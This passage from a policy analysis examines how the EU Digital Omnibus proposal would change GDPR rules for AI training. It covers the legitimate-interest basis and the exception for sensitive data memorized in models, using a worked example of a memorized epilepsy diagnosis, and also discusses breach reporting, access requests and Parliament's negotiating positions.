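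The main disagreement is over whether Article 88bis would leave the balancing test intact. Cornelißen thinks it would, because the article refers to the existing ground, which includes the test. EAIF (2026), which supports much of the package, also considers the test mandatory under the Commission's version. If they are right, noyb overstates the change when it says companies could use the data with virtually no restrictions. But the article would have little effect if regulators balanced the interests as they do now. The legal certainty its supporters want comes from settling some of that balance in advance, which is what noyb objects to. Much would depend on whether courts read "may rely on legitimate interest" as confirming only that the interest is legitimate, or as suggesting that it usually prevails.

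noyb is also unimpressed by the Council's safeguards, which refer to the GDPR's existing duty to take protective measures and its existing right to object. Both mostly apply already. According to Cornelißen, the Council would extend the right to object to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground, which would be new for processing based on a contract, for example. But the Commission's recitals mention an unconditional right to object, whereas under the ordinary right a person has to give reasons relating to her own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. On this point the Council's article seems weaker.

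Some governments also had doubts. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should stay technology-neutral, as Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real personal data. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position as a whole. Germany's main complaints, however, were about trade secrets and cookie banners (websites' requests for permission to track visitors), according to Cornelißen and to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

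### Removing sensitive data, or suppressing them

The first two provisions mainly affect whether a developer may train on personal data. The third sets out what a developer must do when it discovers sensitive data in its training set or model. This third provision matters most for models that memorize personal data, because it would let the developer suppress the sensitive data instead of deleting it.

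ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that a strict reading of the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data would make large-scale training permanently unlawful, because any large web crawl contains some health data. EAIF adds that even finding sensitive data to remove them is processing.

The Commission proposed a new exception with three steps. The developer must take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. If it finds some anyway, in the dataset or in the model, it must remove the data. If removal "requires disproportionate effort", it must instead protect the data, without undue delay, from being used to produce outputs or reaching third parties. Recital 33's main example of disproportionate effort is having to re-engineer a model to remove data "memorised" in it.

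This wording also supports the EDPB's side in its dispute with the Hamburg Commissioner. A rule about removing memorized health data from a model makes sense only if a model can contain such data, as the EDPB holds. If the wording becomes law, the Commissioner's view that language models store no personal data will be very hard to defend.

The Council kept the exception. According to Cornelißen's summary, it covers only incidental and residual sensitive data in the training data, not data that a developer deliberately collected. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of outputs and away from third parties. If the Council's final wording matches the summary, "technically impossible" is a much stricter condition than "disproportionate effort".

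### A diagnosis in a finished model

Suppose a man names his sister on his blog and writes that she has epilepsy. A developer scrapes the blog and trains a general model on it. The developer later discovers that the model, when asked about the sister's health, answers "epilepsy" far more often than it does for similar people outside the training data. She never made the diagnosis public herself, so the GDPR's exception for information that people have clearly made public about themselves does not apply.

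The developer can delete the blog post from its stored training data in minutes, so it must do so under either text. Under the Commission's text, however, the developer could almost certainly call the cost of retraining the model to remove the diagnosis from its weights disproportionate, and install a filter instead. The weights would continue to encode her illness for as long as the company used the model.

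Under the Council's text, the sister could reply that retraining is expensive but technically possible. The developer would probably answer that retraining creates a different model, and that nobody can reliably delete one fact from the existing model. If regulators agreed with the sister, a single memorized diagnosis could force a developer to retrain, whereas the Council's stricter wording would make little difference if they agreed with the developer. Neither version makes clear whether machine unlearning counts as removal when further training could bring the diagnosis back. ztfr.eu criticises the Commission's proposal for giving little guidance on erasing data from a trained model and for leaving important terms unclear.

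Suppression would also be difficult. A filter can block answers that contain both her name and the word "epilepsy". But if an employer asks whether to hire her as a delivery driver, the model could advise against it because of her illness without mentioning the illness. The filter would miss this answer, even though the Commission's text forbids using the diagnosis to produce an output.

The ban on making the data available to third parties could matter even more. A filter is not part of the published weights, so a developer would have to remove the diagnosis before publishing the model or keep the weights private. Neither step would be effective for weights it had already published.

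The feasibility argument for the exception is strong in a case like this. Without the exception, one sentence on a blog could make a model with millions of users unlawful, and retraining would protect the sister only a little better than a good filter on a model that stays on the company's servers. But the exception would also let the company keep the benefit of data it should not have had. HIPAA's return-or-destroy clause is stricter, since a contractor that cannot feasibly destroy patient information may use it only for the purposes that make destruction infeasible. The proposed EU rule does not similarly limit what the developer does with the model.

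The duty to remove data also begins only when the developer identifies them. A developer that never tests its model for diagnoses may never have to remove one, so it has a reason not to test, as does a hospital under HIPAA's Safe Harbor. Recital 33 partly addresses this by requiring appropriate measures throughout the model's life, but a regulator would have to decide how much searching those measures must include.

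The exception would not cover a hospital that trains a model on its patients' notes, because the model needs the health data for its purpose. The hospital would have to rely on one of the GDPR's other exceptions. The proposed exception also would not cover a memorized phone number, which is personal but not sensitive data. The GDPR would therefore expressly accept suppression for diagnoses but not for phone numbers, even though it protects diagnoses more strictly. Developers would probably argue that a filter good enough for a diagnosis is also good enough for a phone number.

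The sister could still ask the company to erase her data, because the proposed rule is an exception to the ban on processing sensitive data, not directly to the right of erasure. But the rule would weaken her request, since one ground for erasure is that the processing is unlawful, and the exception could make it lawful. She could instead object to the processing, and the company would have to erase the data unless it had compelling grounds to continue. The company would then argue that its filter was enough, and a court might well take the new rule as a sign that the legislature agreed.

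### Breaches and access requests

Two smaller changes concern data breaches. Under both the Commission's and the Council's texts, companies would have to report a breach to the regulator only if it was likely to pose a high risk, and the Council would allow 96 hours instead of 72. A company whose model weights were stolen might decide that a few memorized addresses did not pose a high risk, although it could not be sure how many the weights contained.

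The proposal would also make it easier for companies to refuse excessive requests for access to personal data. Under the Commission's recitals, "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" count as excessive. Someone who asks a developer for everything its model encodes about them may be unable to be more specific, because only the developer can inspect the weights.

### Parliament's position and the negotiations

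The European Parliament must agree on its position before it can negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Their joint draft report of June 2026 largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights (MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026)).

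The two lead negotiators disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, said at a consumer organisation's event that she would accept no compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants "a real deregulation agenda" and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. Ströbele Romero reports that other members have proposed more than 1,500 amendments to their draft.

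Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only after that. Any of the provisions could still change or disappear, so a developer that finds the sister's diagnosis in its model today cannot rely on the proposed exception and has to comply with the current GDPR.
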